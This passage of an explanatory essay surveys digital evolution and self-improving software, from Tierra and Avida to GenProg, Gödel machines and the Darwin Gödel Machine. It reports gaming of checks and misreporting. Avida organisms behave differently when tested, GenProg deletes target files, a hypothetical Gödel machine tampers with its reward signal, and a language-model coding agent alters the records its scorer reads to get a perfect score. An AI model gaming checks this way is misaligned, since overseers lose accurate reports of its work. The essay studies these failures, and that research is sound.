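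The surviving hyper-parasites were closely related, and some of their descendants came to depend on each other. To measure itself again, a 61-instruction cooperator jumped to a marker at the end of an organism. If a similar organism lay just before it in memory, execution landed at the end of that neighbour and continued into the cooperator's own beginning, but without such a neighbour the method failed. Ray thought cooperation spread because it allowed shorter templates and therefore a shorter program. The 27-instruction cheats then occupied the gaps between cooperators, intercepted the jumps, and used the processors for themselves.

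Nobody had programmed any of these relationships. Ray tested some of them by putting chosen types together with mutation switched off. In one test, 20 sizes of host competed for 30 million instructions and only eight survived. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. Parasites therefore increased the variety Ray wanted to see.

The biological names warrant more caution than the mechanisms they describe. Ray, who trained as an ecologist, admitted that "what we see is what we know" and expected specialists in other fields to notice different things.

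### Why some runs shrank and others grew

Tierra had no fitness function, but Ray still had to decide how much processor time each organism received. The length of an organism's turn depended on its size and on a setting called the slicer power, *p*:

```
turn length    = c × size^p
turns per copy = (k × size) / (c × size^p)
               = (k / c) × size^(1 − p)
```

Here *c* is a constant, and *k* is the number of instructions a program executes for each one it copies, which is about ten for the ancestor. If two organisms have the same *k*, the setting alone determines which copies itself sooner. The table gives the number of turns each organism needs to copy itself, relative to an 80-instruction organism.

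| Slicer power | 40 instructions | 80 instructions | 160 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

When the setting favoured small organisms, programs shrank to a limit of 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 instructions of processor time, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. Some runs got stuck at longer programs, so evolution did not always find the best solution.

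When the setting favoured large organisms, they usually grew to several hundred instructions and stopped, but in one run they passed 23,000. With a neutral setting, lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Organisms 400 to 800 instructions long then took over within one or two million executed instructions.

Ray reported in 1991 that two communities died soon after their main organisms grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. The error rate per instruction had stayed the same, so longer programs were copied with more errors, and eventually hardly any offspring matched their parents.

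Evolution also produced improvements that the setting did not dictate. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a 36-instruction organism that copied three instructions in each pass through its loop instead of one. This technique, called loop unrolling, saves time spent on checking and jumping back. The same organism had another adaptation that doubled its share of processor time without making it any better at copying. The slicer, which allotted that time, was the nearest thing Tierra had to an evaluator.

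### The hope for growing complexity

Ray hoped to get beyond short, fast programs to something like the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animal appeared within a geologically short time. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2002) found that longer organisms were not a step towards such an explosion.

In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish ran Tierra with the neutral setting for six billion instructions and tested how the resulting organisms affected one another. For each organism, he counted the positions where at least one possible change would alter its behaviour. The ancestor had 62 such positions out of 80, while an organism of 397 instructions that appeared much later had only 28. Lengths reached 526 during the run, but complexity did not increase, so the extra length was mostly padding, as in bloated genetic programs.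 Standish described a dilemma in which pressure for small size produced extremely simple organisms, but removing it produced larger ones that were no more complex.

In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray acknowledged that Tierra "inevitably" came to a permanent halt after a long period of rich evolution. Standish reported the common view that organisms quickly exhaust the possibilities of such a simple world. Ray responded with Network Tierra, which ran only in the idle time of about 150 computers around the world. When someone began using a machine, Tierra went to sleep on it, and any organism sent there died. Organisms that could find fast, idle machines should therefore have had an advantage.

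The new ancestor had ten "cells", which were processors running different parts of one program. Two copied the program, and eight collected data about other machines and recommended where to send the offspring. Ray defined success as the evolution of a third type of cell.

In the early runs, the organisms lost their sensory cells. Ray (1998), in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, traced this to bugs that hid about 90% of the network from the organisms. The sensors used time and memory but gave almost no useful information, so organisms without them copied themselves faster. One typical descendant had 256 cells, the maximum the system allowed, all devoted to copying. Its program had grown from 320 bytes to 4,352, but it used only 125 of them. The organism moved between machines at random.

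Ray reported that the sensory cells persisted indefinitely after the programmers fixed the bugs in autumn 1997. This accidental comparison is good evidence that the sensors survived only while they helped organisms reproduce, even though Ray had wanted them in both versions.

The sensory cells later split their work between two types, bringing the total to three. This met Ray's measure of success but was far from a Cambrian explosion. Standish judged in 2002 that the project had not achieved its intended growth in complexity. Ray wrote that evolution in computers might approach the power of biological evolution or fall ten orders of magnitude short, and that no evidence yet favoured either outcome.

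### Paying for logic in Avida

Ray had also suggested making digital organisms useful by inserting working code into them and rewarding good results with processor time. Avida, which Clune and colleagues used to study mutation rates, uses a similar reward. Its organisms receive numbers as input, and those that output the correct result of a logic function get extra processor time.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how complex abilities evolve by making digital organisms run faster if they performed any of nine logic functions. The easiest functions doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they agree, so 0110 and 0101 give 1100. The organisms' only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 when both bits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires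 at least five NANDs in the right arrangement.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but perform none of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, the team rewarded only EQU, and EQU never evolved. The difference is much too large to be due to chance. Without rewards for simpler functions, an organism with half of the necessary code had no advantage over one with none.

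Populations reached complex functions by different routes, so no single simpler function was essential. According to *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, the first organisms to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but depended on many earlier ones. Some of those earlier mutations had been harmful when they occurred.

Avida produced the growth in complexity that Tierra had not, but the researchers had chosen what would count as progress. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* objects that Avida's organisms do not interact directly, and that their evolution would stagnate without tasks imposed from outside. Tierra's organisms did create new problems for one another to adapt to, but they eventually stopped doing so.

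### Organisms that behaved differently in the test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University and a co-author of the EQU study, found that Avida's organisms could evolve around a restriction too. Lehman and colleagues include the case in their collection. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Some become robust, so mutations do less damage, but others perform more tasks and copy themselves faster. To study robustness alone, he wanted to stop copying speeds from rising.

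After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while inputs in the main population varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. They passed because they seemed not to reproduce, and then they copied themselves quickly in the main population. A mutation that made copying depend on an input value would have been enough to produce this behavior, without any understanding of the test, because the screening deleted fast-copying organisms unless they had such a mutation.

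Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main population. This helped, but speeds still rose, because some organisms evolved to use the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test. Among ten such mutants, there was a 99.9% chance that at least one would pass, and its descendants could then spread.

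Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying speeds along each family line in the main population and deleted any organism as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors. Because he was now measuring the organisms where they lived, behaving differently in a test no longer helped them, and only those that stayed slow avoided deletion.

The test measured speed accurately, and no organism altered it or its results. But speed in the test was a proxy for speed in the population, and selection favoured organisms whose speed differed between the two. The account, written by the researcher who ran the experiment, omits the number of runs and the evolved code, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

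### Replicators from random code

Ray and Ofria began with hand-written organisms, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random code that could not copy itself. Their main system has no fitness score. The computer repeatedly picks two short programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and separates them again. The programs' language, a variant of the minimal language Brainfuck, lets running code overwrite itself and the program it is joined to.

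Self-copying programs tended to arise even when the researchers switched off random mutation. Once a program overwrites its partner with a copy of itself, both copies can do the same to new partners. If this worked at every meeting, a single replicator would take over a population of 100,000 programs in about 20 rounds. The dynamics became more complicated after the first replicators appeared.

It is less clear how much interaction between programs contributes to the emergence of replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that Koza had already found self-copying Lisp programs by random search. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up on the Brainfuck system, credits Vassilis Papadopoulos with the point that replicators can be found quickly at random. If short replicators are common enough in a language, chance alone will soon produce one, and interaction matters mainly for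 spreading it. Ashford and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the rules that run the code stay fixed in the Brainfuck system, while Barricelli experimented with different rules of interaction.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) returned to Core War, with a language model writing the changes to the warriors. This probably avoids the problem Ray saw in the game, since a model can make sensible edits where random ones would break the code. Each round produces a new warrior to fight those from earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the warriors converged on a single general-purpose behaviour. A trick that beats one opponent is little use against a growing collection of them, so the contest favours generalists. In Tierra, by contrast, organisms faced only their current neighbours, and a specialist such as the 27-instruction cheat could do well as long as it had cooperators to exploit.

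### Is it drift if only the experimenter had an aim?

In Tierra, the pressure to leave copies was the same at the end of a run as at the beginning, but the way organisms met it changed. At first they copied themselves, and later they used a neighbour's code or took over a neighbour's processor. Any drift was therefore relative to what the experimenter wanted.

A useful test for goal drift is whether the experimenter could have said beforehand what would count as failure. Ofria's experiment shows goal drift in the broad sense, because copying speeds were supposed to stay level and they rose. The early runs of Network Tierra also qualify, because Ray built an organism with sensory cells, hoped for more types of cell, and at first got fewer. Later runs moved towards Ray's aim, as a third type evolved. The term fits the original Tierra less well, because its evolution moved towards Ray's hopes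 for a time and then stopped, rather than moving further away from them. It hardly fits Barricelli's first runs or the random Brainfuck programs, because those researchers wanted to find out whether self-copying patterns would arise, and any answer would have served their purpose.

Without a fitness score, an experimenter loses the main means of controlling what programs evolve towards. In a 1991 discussion of what Tierra had achieved, Ray quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices able to evolve their own standards would not be useful to people, because those standards "might well diverge" from ours.

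## If programs cannot change the scoring rule, is the aim safe?

Cariani warned about devices that can change their own standards. Researchers who want useful results usually avoid this by writing a fitness function that the evolving programs cannot edit. The aim can still be lost, because programs can score well without doing what the researcher wanted, exploit errors in the simulator that tests them, or damage the files that the fitness function reads.

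### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at Thinking Machines, evolved simulated creatures that walked, swam and jumped. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks with a small network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. The body and the network evolved together. A typical population had 300 creatures. In each generation, the best-scoring fifth survived and their offspring replaced the rest.

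The walking score was a creature's average ground speed in a ten-second test. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

Taller towers scored higher because they moved farther when they fell. If a rigid tower topples without its base sliding, its midpoint lands half its height away. A 20-metre tower therefore moves 10 metres in the 10-second test, an average of 1 metre per second, and a 40-metre tower averages 2. Growing taller also takes no muscles, whereas walking requires several joints to move in the right order.

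Sims solved this by letting each creature collapse before the test began. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall creature could not gain speed by falling during the test. Evolution then produced creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled.

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, had more trouble with jumping. At first, a creature's score was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

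Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. A tower's base never leaves the ground, so standing still now earned nothing. But some scores rose nearly tenfold, and they came from creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. These creatures kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Krcah's new measure tracked the height of one particular block, which a creature could raise by turning upside down. Sims had scored jumps by the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment. The upturned pole scores almost nothing on that measure, because its head is near the ground. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Krcah tried Sims's measure, or whether any later measure worked.

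### Errors in the simulator

Sims's measure of jumping was sound, but his simulator had errors that helped some creatures score well. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Swimmers benefited from a different error. The simulator calculated movement in short time steps, using a simple method that became inaccurate when parts moved quickly, so creatures could gain speed by twitching small parts. Sims replaced this method with one that estimated its own error and adjusted the length of the steps.

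Robert Feldt ran into a similar problem in 1997 while evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter after 999,999. Zero force counted as no stress on the aircraft or pilot, which earned a perfect score.

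Neither Sims's creatures nor Feldt's programs altered their simulators, so protecting the simulators' code would have made no difference. The errors appeared only with extreme designs, and a simulated aircraft with sensible brakes would never have revealed the overflow in Feldt's simulator.

Fixing one error in a scoring rule may expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The program put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next run's result violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

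### A circuit that suited one chip

Testing every candidate in the physical world avoids simulator errors. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes evolving circuits directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuits had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

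The circuits could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock or other timing device. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, while a single cycle of the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Each candidate received ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. Its score was:

```
fitness = | k1 × (total output during 1 kHz tones)
          − k2 × (total output during 10 kHz tones) | / 10
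```

The constants k1 and k2 differ by less than 1%, but when Thompson set them equal, the population never evolved beyond circuits that merely passed the input straight to the output, because slight effects in the measurement gave those circuits a positive score. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero. An earlier score, which recorded only whether the output counted as high or low, had failed because it did not reward small improvements.

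By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task perfectly. Only 32 of its cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, but holding those cells at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the lab and exploited quirks of one chip. Thompson's own measurements showed a weaker dependence on both. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, and outside that range its output flickered for a small fraction of the time. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population again included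 a perfect circuit.

Thompson wanted to find out whether evolved circuits could use physical effects that designers normally exclude, and by that standard the experiment succeeded. A manufacturer would want a design that worked on every chip, but the score did not test for that. Even chips of the same model differ. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that one hand-made oscillator, loaded onto four chips of the same model, ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz.

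To remedy this, Thompson planned to test for what the manufacturer would need by trying each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Thompson later created a controlled test environment for this, called the Evolvatron.

Physical tests can also measure the wrong thing. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator, scoring each circuit by how close its pulse count over one second came to a target. The best circuit hit the target, but its pulses were irregular, and in repeated measurements the rate was off by as much as 100 pulses per second.

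The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) satisfied the scoring rule by running at a multiple of the target frequency. This can work when a device measures a signal too rarely. At 1,000 measurements per second, for example, a signal of 1,100 cycles per second gives the same readings as one of 100.

### The empty list and the deleted files

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. Its users supply tests, and each candidate repair scores higher the more tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

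In another experiment, candidates had to reproduce a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many plainly broken candidates suddenly got perfect scores. One of them had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing.

Both mistakes are easy to make. These two lines of Python are an illustration, not the original code:

```
in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))
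errors   = sum(a != b for a, b in zip(output, target))
```

The function "zip" pairs the items of two lists and stops when the shorter list runs out. If the output is empty, there are no pairs to compare, so "in_order" is true. If the target is empty, "errors" is zero whatever the program outputs.

The sorting test measured order accurately, but it also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Deleting the files changed the data that the scoring rule read, although the rule itself stayed fixed. This corrupted the evaluator, as H59 did in EURISKO when it falsified the list of discoverers.

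Only H59 benefited from its forgery, however, whereas the deletion gave every candidate a perfect score. Selection therefore could not favor the candidate that had deleted the files, so the deletion was probably a lucky accident rather than an evolved skill. Giving each candidate a disposable copy of the files would have prevented it.

### How many repairs were correct?

In 2012, Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked GenProg's published patches (its proposed code changes) and patches from two related systems, AE and RSRepair. RSRepair uses random search instead of evolution.

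| System | Patches checked | Passed the tests | Correct | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

GenProg accepted 304 patches that gave wrong output on its own tests. Of these, 137 were for libtiff, a set of image-processing tools. Nearly all the libtiff tests checked only that the program reported finishing normally, not that the image it produced was correct.

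The other 167 were for the programming language PHP, and these patches could interfere with the evaluator. The script that ran the tests was written in PHP. No patch edited the script, but GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could make the script report success after a test had failed. GenProg also counted some crashes as passes because it read only part of the number that records how a program ended.

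Another 105 patches passed the tests but were still wrong. Of the 110 that passed, 104 amounted to deleting code or making a function stop early. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. Patches for libtiff removed a faulty safety check, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code.

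Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove or bypass code. Its patches passed the tests for 27 bugs and were correct for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

Better tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches but did not lead it to right ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it produced no patches.

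GenProg may have been unable to construct the correct patches, or its search may have failed to find them. Most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so a candidate patch got no credit for partial progress on the bug.

According to Qi and colleagues, the developers of the GenProg benchmark knew about the errors and were correcting them. By the time the study was submitted, they had fixed the crash problem, but the PHP tests still ran on the patched version and the libtiff tests still ignored the output.

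Qi and colleagues were presenting a rival system, but others can check their evidence. GenProg's team had published its patches and tests, and Qi and colleagues published a test case for each wrong patch. Because many of the 414 patches were for the same bugs, counting bugs is more informative than counting patches. Of the 55 bugs reported as fixed, 37 had no patch that passed the tests, 16 had only wrong patches that passed, and two had correct patches.

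In many newer systems, a language model writes the changes, but fixed tests still score them. Even an accurate score can mislead. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, tuning the numbers in earlier code usually matched the late gains, so those gains were not evidence of a better algorithm.

### What can 32 anecdotes show?

Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the 32 are not failures, since two of the paper's four categories cover valid solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resembled biology.

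The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors, so the stories are first-hand. Some also have other support. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, for instance, Sims points to video outtakes of the creatures' "unexpected methods of cheating". But the organisers were looking for surprises, and nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. The collection therefore shows that such failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often.

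Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that such papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed attempts before it. The GenProg study avoids both biases by checking every patch in a published set, but its figures apply only to a few similar tools and one set of bugs.

### Repairing the score

The number of attempts needed to close a loophole varied widely.

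| Experiment | Loophole | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | Falling over | Let creatures collapse before the test | Worked |
| Networks learning which foods were poisonous | Food and poison alternated, so the networks ignored the food and alternated too | Random order | Worked |
| Soft robots | Tiny bodies sank into the ground between time steps, and the simulator pushed them out | More damping, a minimum size and a new way of setting the time step | Worked |
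| Ofria's organisms in Avida | Copying slowly only in the test | Random inputs, then tracking speed in the main population | Second repair worked |
| Krcah's jumpers | Standing tall, then flipping over | New measure of height | New loophole; no final repair reported |
| Punch's carbon atoms | All atoms at one point | Changed the physical model | New loophole; project abandoned |
| GenProg, rerun by Qi and colleagues | Deleting features | Stronger tests, twice | No wrong patches, but no correct ones |

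In one project, GenProg's users also limited processor time, and programs evolved that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses almost no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that new fitness functions or bans on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all the GenProg cases they describe, but they do not say how many attempts this took.

Most of the repairs that worked removed what the programs had been exploiting. For example, a creature that has already collapsed cannot gain speed by falling, and a network cannot follow a pattern in a random sequence. Krcah's repair excluded only the trick he had seen, motionless towers, so tall creatures could still turn their height into a score in another way.

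People usually found the loopholes by looking at what the programs did. Judging by the scores alone, Krcah's creatures seemed to have become much better at jumping, and the somersaults became obvious only when he watched them move. It is harder to see what a software patch does. In an earlier study, programmers worked with code that GenProg had repaired, and the researchers concluded that the programmers could maintain these patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues found no sign in that study that any of the programmers had noticed the patches were wrong.

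## Can a system be made to check its own rewrites?

Lenat inspected EURISKO every morning, and Qi and colleagues had to check GenProg's patches themselves. People can't keep this up for a system that changes itself thousands of times a day. Some designers have therefore made the system test each change to its own code and keep only the changes that pass. They have based these tests on records of past reward, mathematical proof and coding benchmarks.

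### Undoing changes that did not pay

Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis proposed programs that improve their own methods of improvement, but it lacked a reliable way to keep only the useful changes. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the method Schmidhuber later developed for this, the success-story algorithm. The algorithm undoes a self-modification unless reward has come in faster since that change than since the previous surviving change.

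The system acts according to a table of probabilities, its policy, and some of its actions alter the table. Before each alteration, it saves the old values on a stack. From time to time it runs a check, which compares the rates of reward since earlier checks. For each earlier check whose changes still stand, it works out the average reward per unit of time since then. These rates must rise from the oldest check to the newest, starting from the average over the system's whole life:

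```
rate since check k = (reward now − reward at check k) / (time now − time of check k)

lifetime rate < rate since check 1 < rate since check 2 < ...
```

If the last rate is too low, the system restores the values it had at that point and repeats the comparison with the remaining changes.

Suppose a system has earned 20 units of reward by time 100. It changed itself at time 60, when it had earned 10 units, and again at time 80, when it had earned 16.

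| Counting from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Time 60 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Time 80 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |

The system undoes the later change because it has earned an average of 0.20 since then, less than the 0.25 it has averaged since the earlier change. It keeps the earlier change because 0.25 is more than its lifetime average of 0.20. The later change did not bring earnings below the lifetime average, but the system had been earning 0.30 between times 60 and 80.

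The system may later undo any change it has kept. If it earned nothing more until time 140, its rate since time 60 would fall to 0.125, below its lifetime rate of about 0.143, and it would undo the earlier change as well. The change might not have caused the decline, since rewards could have become scarcer in the environment. A useless change can also survive by luck, or because the system made it between the same two checks as a good one. The algorithm keeps or undoes such changes together.

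The rate since a change includes everything the system earned later, so a change can also survive by making later changes better.

In one experiment, a simulated agent searched a maze for up to seven goals. A search procedure tried out short programs for moving around, and each success made the instructions of the winning program more likely to appear in later ones. But after the agent found the fifth goal, the probabilities fitted the simplest route to it so closely that a program for the sixth became hard to find. As time passed without reward, the success-story algorithm undid recent changes to the probabilities, which made the instruction needed for the sixth goal likely enough again. The agent found the first six goals in 85,000 steps the first time it faced that set, compared with 192,000 without the algorithm.

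Over the whole experiment, the algorithm cut the total number of steps from 1.82 million to 873,000. At the end, 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 learning rates for each method and reported the best results. At many of the other rates, learning without the algorithm failed on some goals, but with it the agent found every goal at every rate.

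The search procedure in the maze was fixed, but another experiment let the system build its own learning procedure. The system had seven simple instructions, one of which could raise the probability of any instruction, including itself. It had to compute a series of functions, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials it computed the last one almost perfectly, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. By then it had modified itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those changes remained. The gradual increase in difficulty also helped, so the comparison with random search doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed.

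This system had no instruction for altering its reward or its saved values, so it could not falsify its record as H59 did in EURISKO. But it could influence when the next check took place. Schmidhuber and colleagues allowed this because rewards may arrive long after the change that made them possible, and an early check would misjudge such a change. A bad change that delayed the check would stay in force longer. The delay could not last indefinitely, because every instruction kept a probability of at least 0.001, so the one that led to a check would eventually be selected.

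The algorithm guarantees only that the surviving changes form a history of rising reward. A system that never changes itself meets this condition trivially, and in an environment where reward falls whatever the system does, no change can last. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, still described the algorithm as a simple, general method "waiting to be re-discovered".

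### Proof before a rewrite

The success-story algorithm judges a change only after the change has been in force for a while, so a disastrous one can do its damage before the next check. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a system that must prove in advance that a rewrite will help. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine would work like this:

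1. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms, which are statements it takes to be true. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and a utility function that gives a value to its expected future.
2. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof about it. The proof has to show that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than running the old code and continuing to search.
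3. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has a million steps left to run and earns 0.20 units of reward per step. One rewrite would take 1,000 steps and then raise the rate to 0.25, for a total of 249,750 units instead of 200,000. But if the old code would, after 100,000 steps, find an equally quick rewrite that raises the rate to 0.30, waiting for it would earn 289,700. Making the first rewrite would be a mistake, unless the new code would also go on to find the better one.

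The machine avoids such mistakes because the value of running the old code includes everything the old code would find later, so a proof that the rewrite is better also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls these rewrites "globally optimal" in this sense, though the new program may not be the best one possible.

The proof also covers a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. This deals with Lenat's problem in EURISKO, where rules could edit any check on them. A Gödel machine may edit its checker, but only after the existing checker has accepted a proof that the edit is worthwhile.

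The same reasoning applies to rewrites of the machine's goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes changes to an agent's future behaviour from changes to its utility function. A Gödel machine judges every rewrite by the utility function it has at the time. If that function is based on the number of parcels delivered, a rewrite that made the machine value empty vans instead would normally lead to fewer deliveries, so no sound proof could show that it was an improvement.

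Schmidhuber proved the guarantee for a given utility function and consistent axioms. If the axioms contradict one another, a machine using standard logic can prove anything from them, including that a ruinous rewrite is worth making. If they describe its surroundings wrongly, the machine can prove that a rewrite will help when it won't. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise describes a proof of improvement as relative to a specified utility function.

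A correct proof can also serve the wrong aim. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever a two-bit input reads 11. Suppose the owners send 11 for each parcel delivered. If the machine can prove that tampering with the sender would produce more 11s than delivering parcels, then under its design it switches to tampering. The rewrite would pass the check because the axioms base reward on the signal rather than on deliveries.

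No one has run a full Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version "remained elusive" until agents based on language models arrived, and those agents use tests instead of proofs. One obstacle is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's proof searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and its running time includes a factor of one divided by the probability of guessing the right program. If that program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 equally likely ones, the factor is 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. The machine could in principle make the searcher faster, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof justifying the change.

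Gödel's theorems imply that some improvements have no proof. This did not worry Schmidhuber, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers regularly adopt unproven improvements after testing them.

### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the engineers' approach. They thought that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven to help. A new testing tool, for example, might help a coding agent built on one language model and confuse one built on another.

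The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent can rewrite its own tools and working methods, but the model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies its own test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

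Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen as parents. An agent that scores 50% gets a weight of 0.5 while it has no offspring and 0.1 once it has four. An agent that scores 30% and has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system sometimes builds on weaker agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects. On a sample of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

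| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that rejected every drop in score would have cut off that line. The success-story algorithm might have undone such steps, depending on when it ran its next check. Jeff Clune, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's senior authors, had found with colleagues that selection for immediate fitness in Avida kept populations from crossing fitness valleys. The archive also avoids this problem.

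An agent can score well on a small set of problems by luck. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 14% and tried 50 problems, the luckiest would probably solve about 13, a score of 26%. The best agent scored 38%, well above that. On the full Polyglot benchmark it scored 30.7%, a large improvement on the starting agent's 14.2% but a smaller one than the sample suggested. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats this as a general problem for systems that choose their own changes on limited evidence, because the range of programs they can reach can be too large to judge from the data.

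The gains also depended on the language model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with the model o3-mini, beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point when both used either of two Claude models. The improvements on Polyglot may therefore have been largely specific to o3-mini.

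### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a different problem. Their language model sometimes reported using a tool, and described the results, when it had not used the tool. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Another reached 2 after only two modifications, but it had changed the records that the scoring code relied on, and the problem remained.

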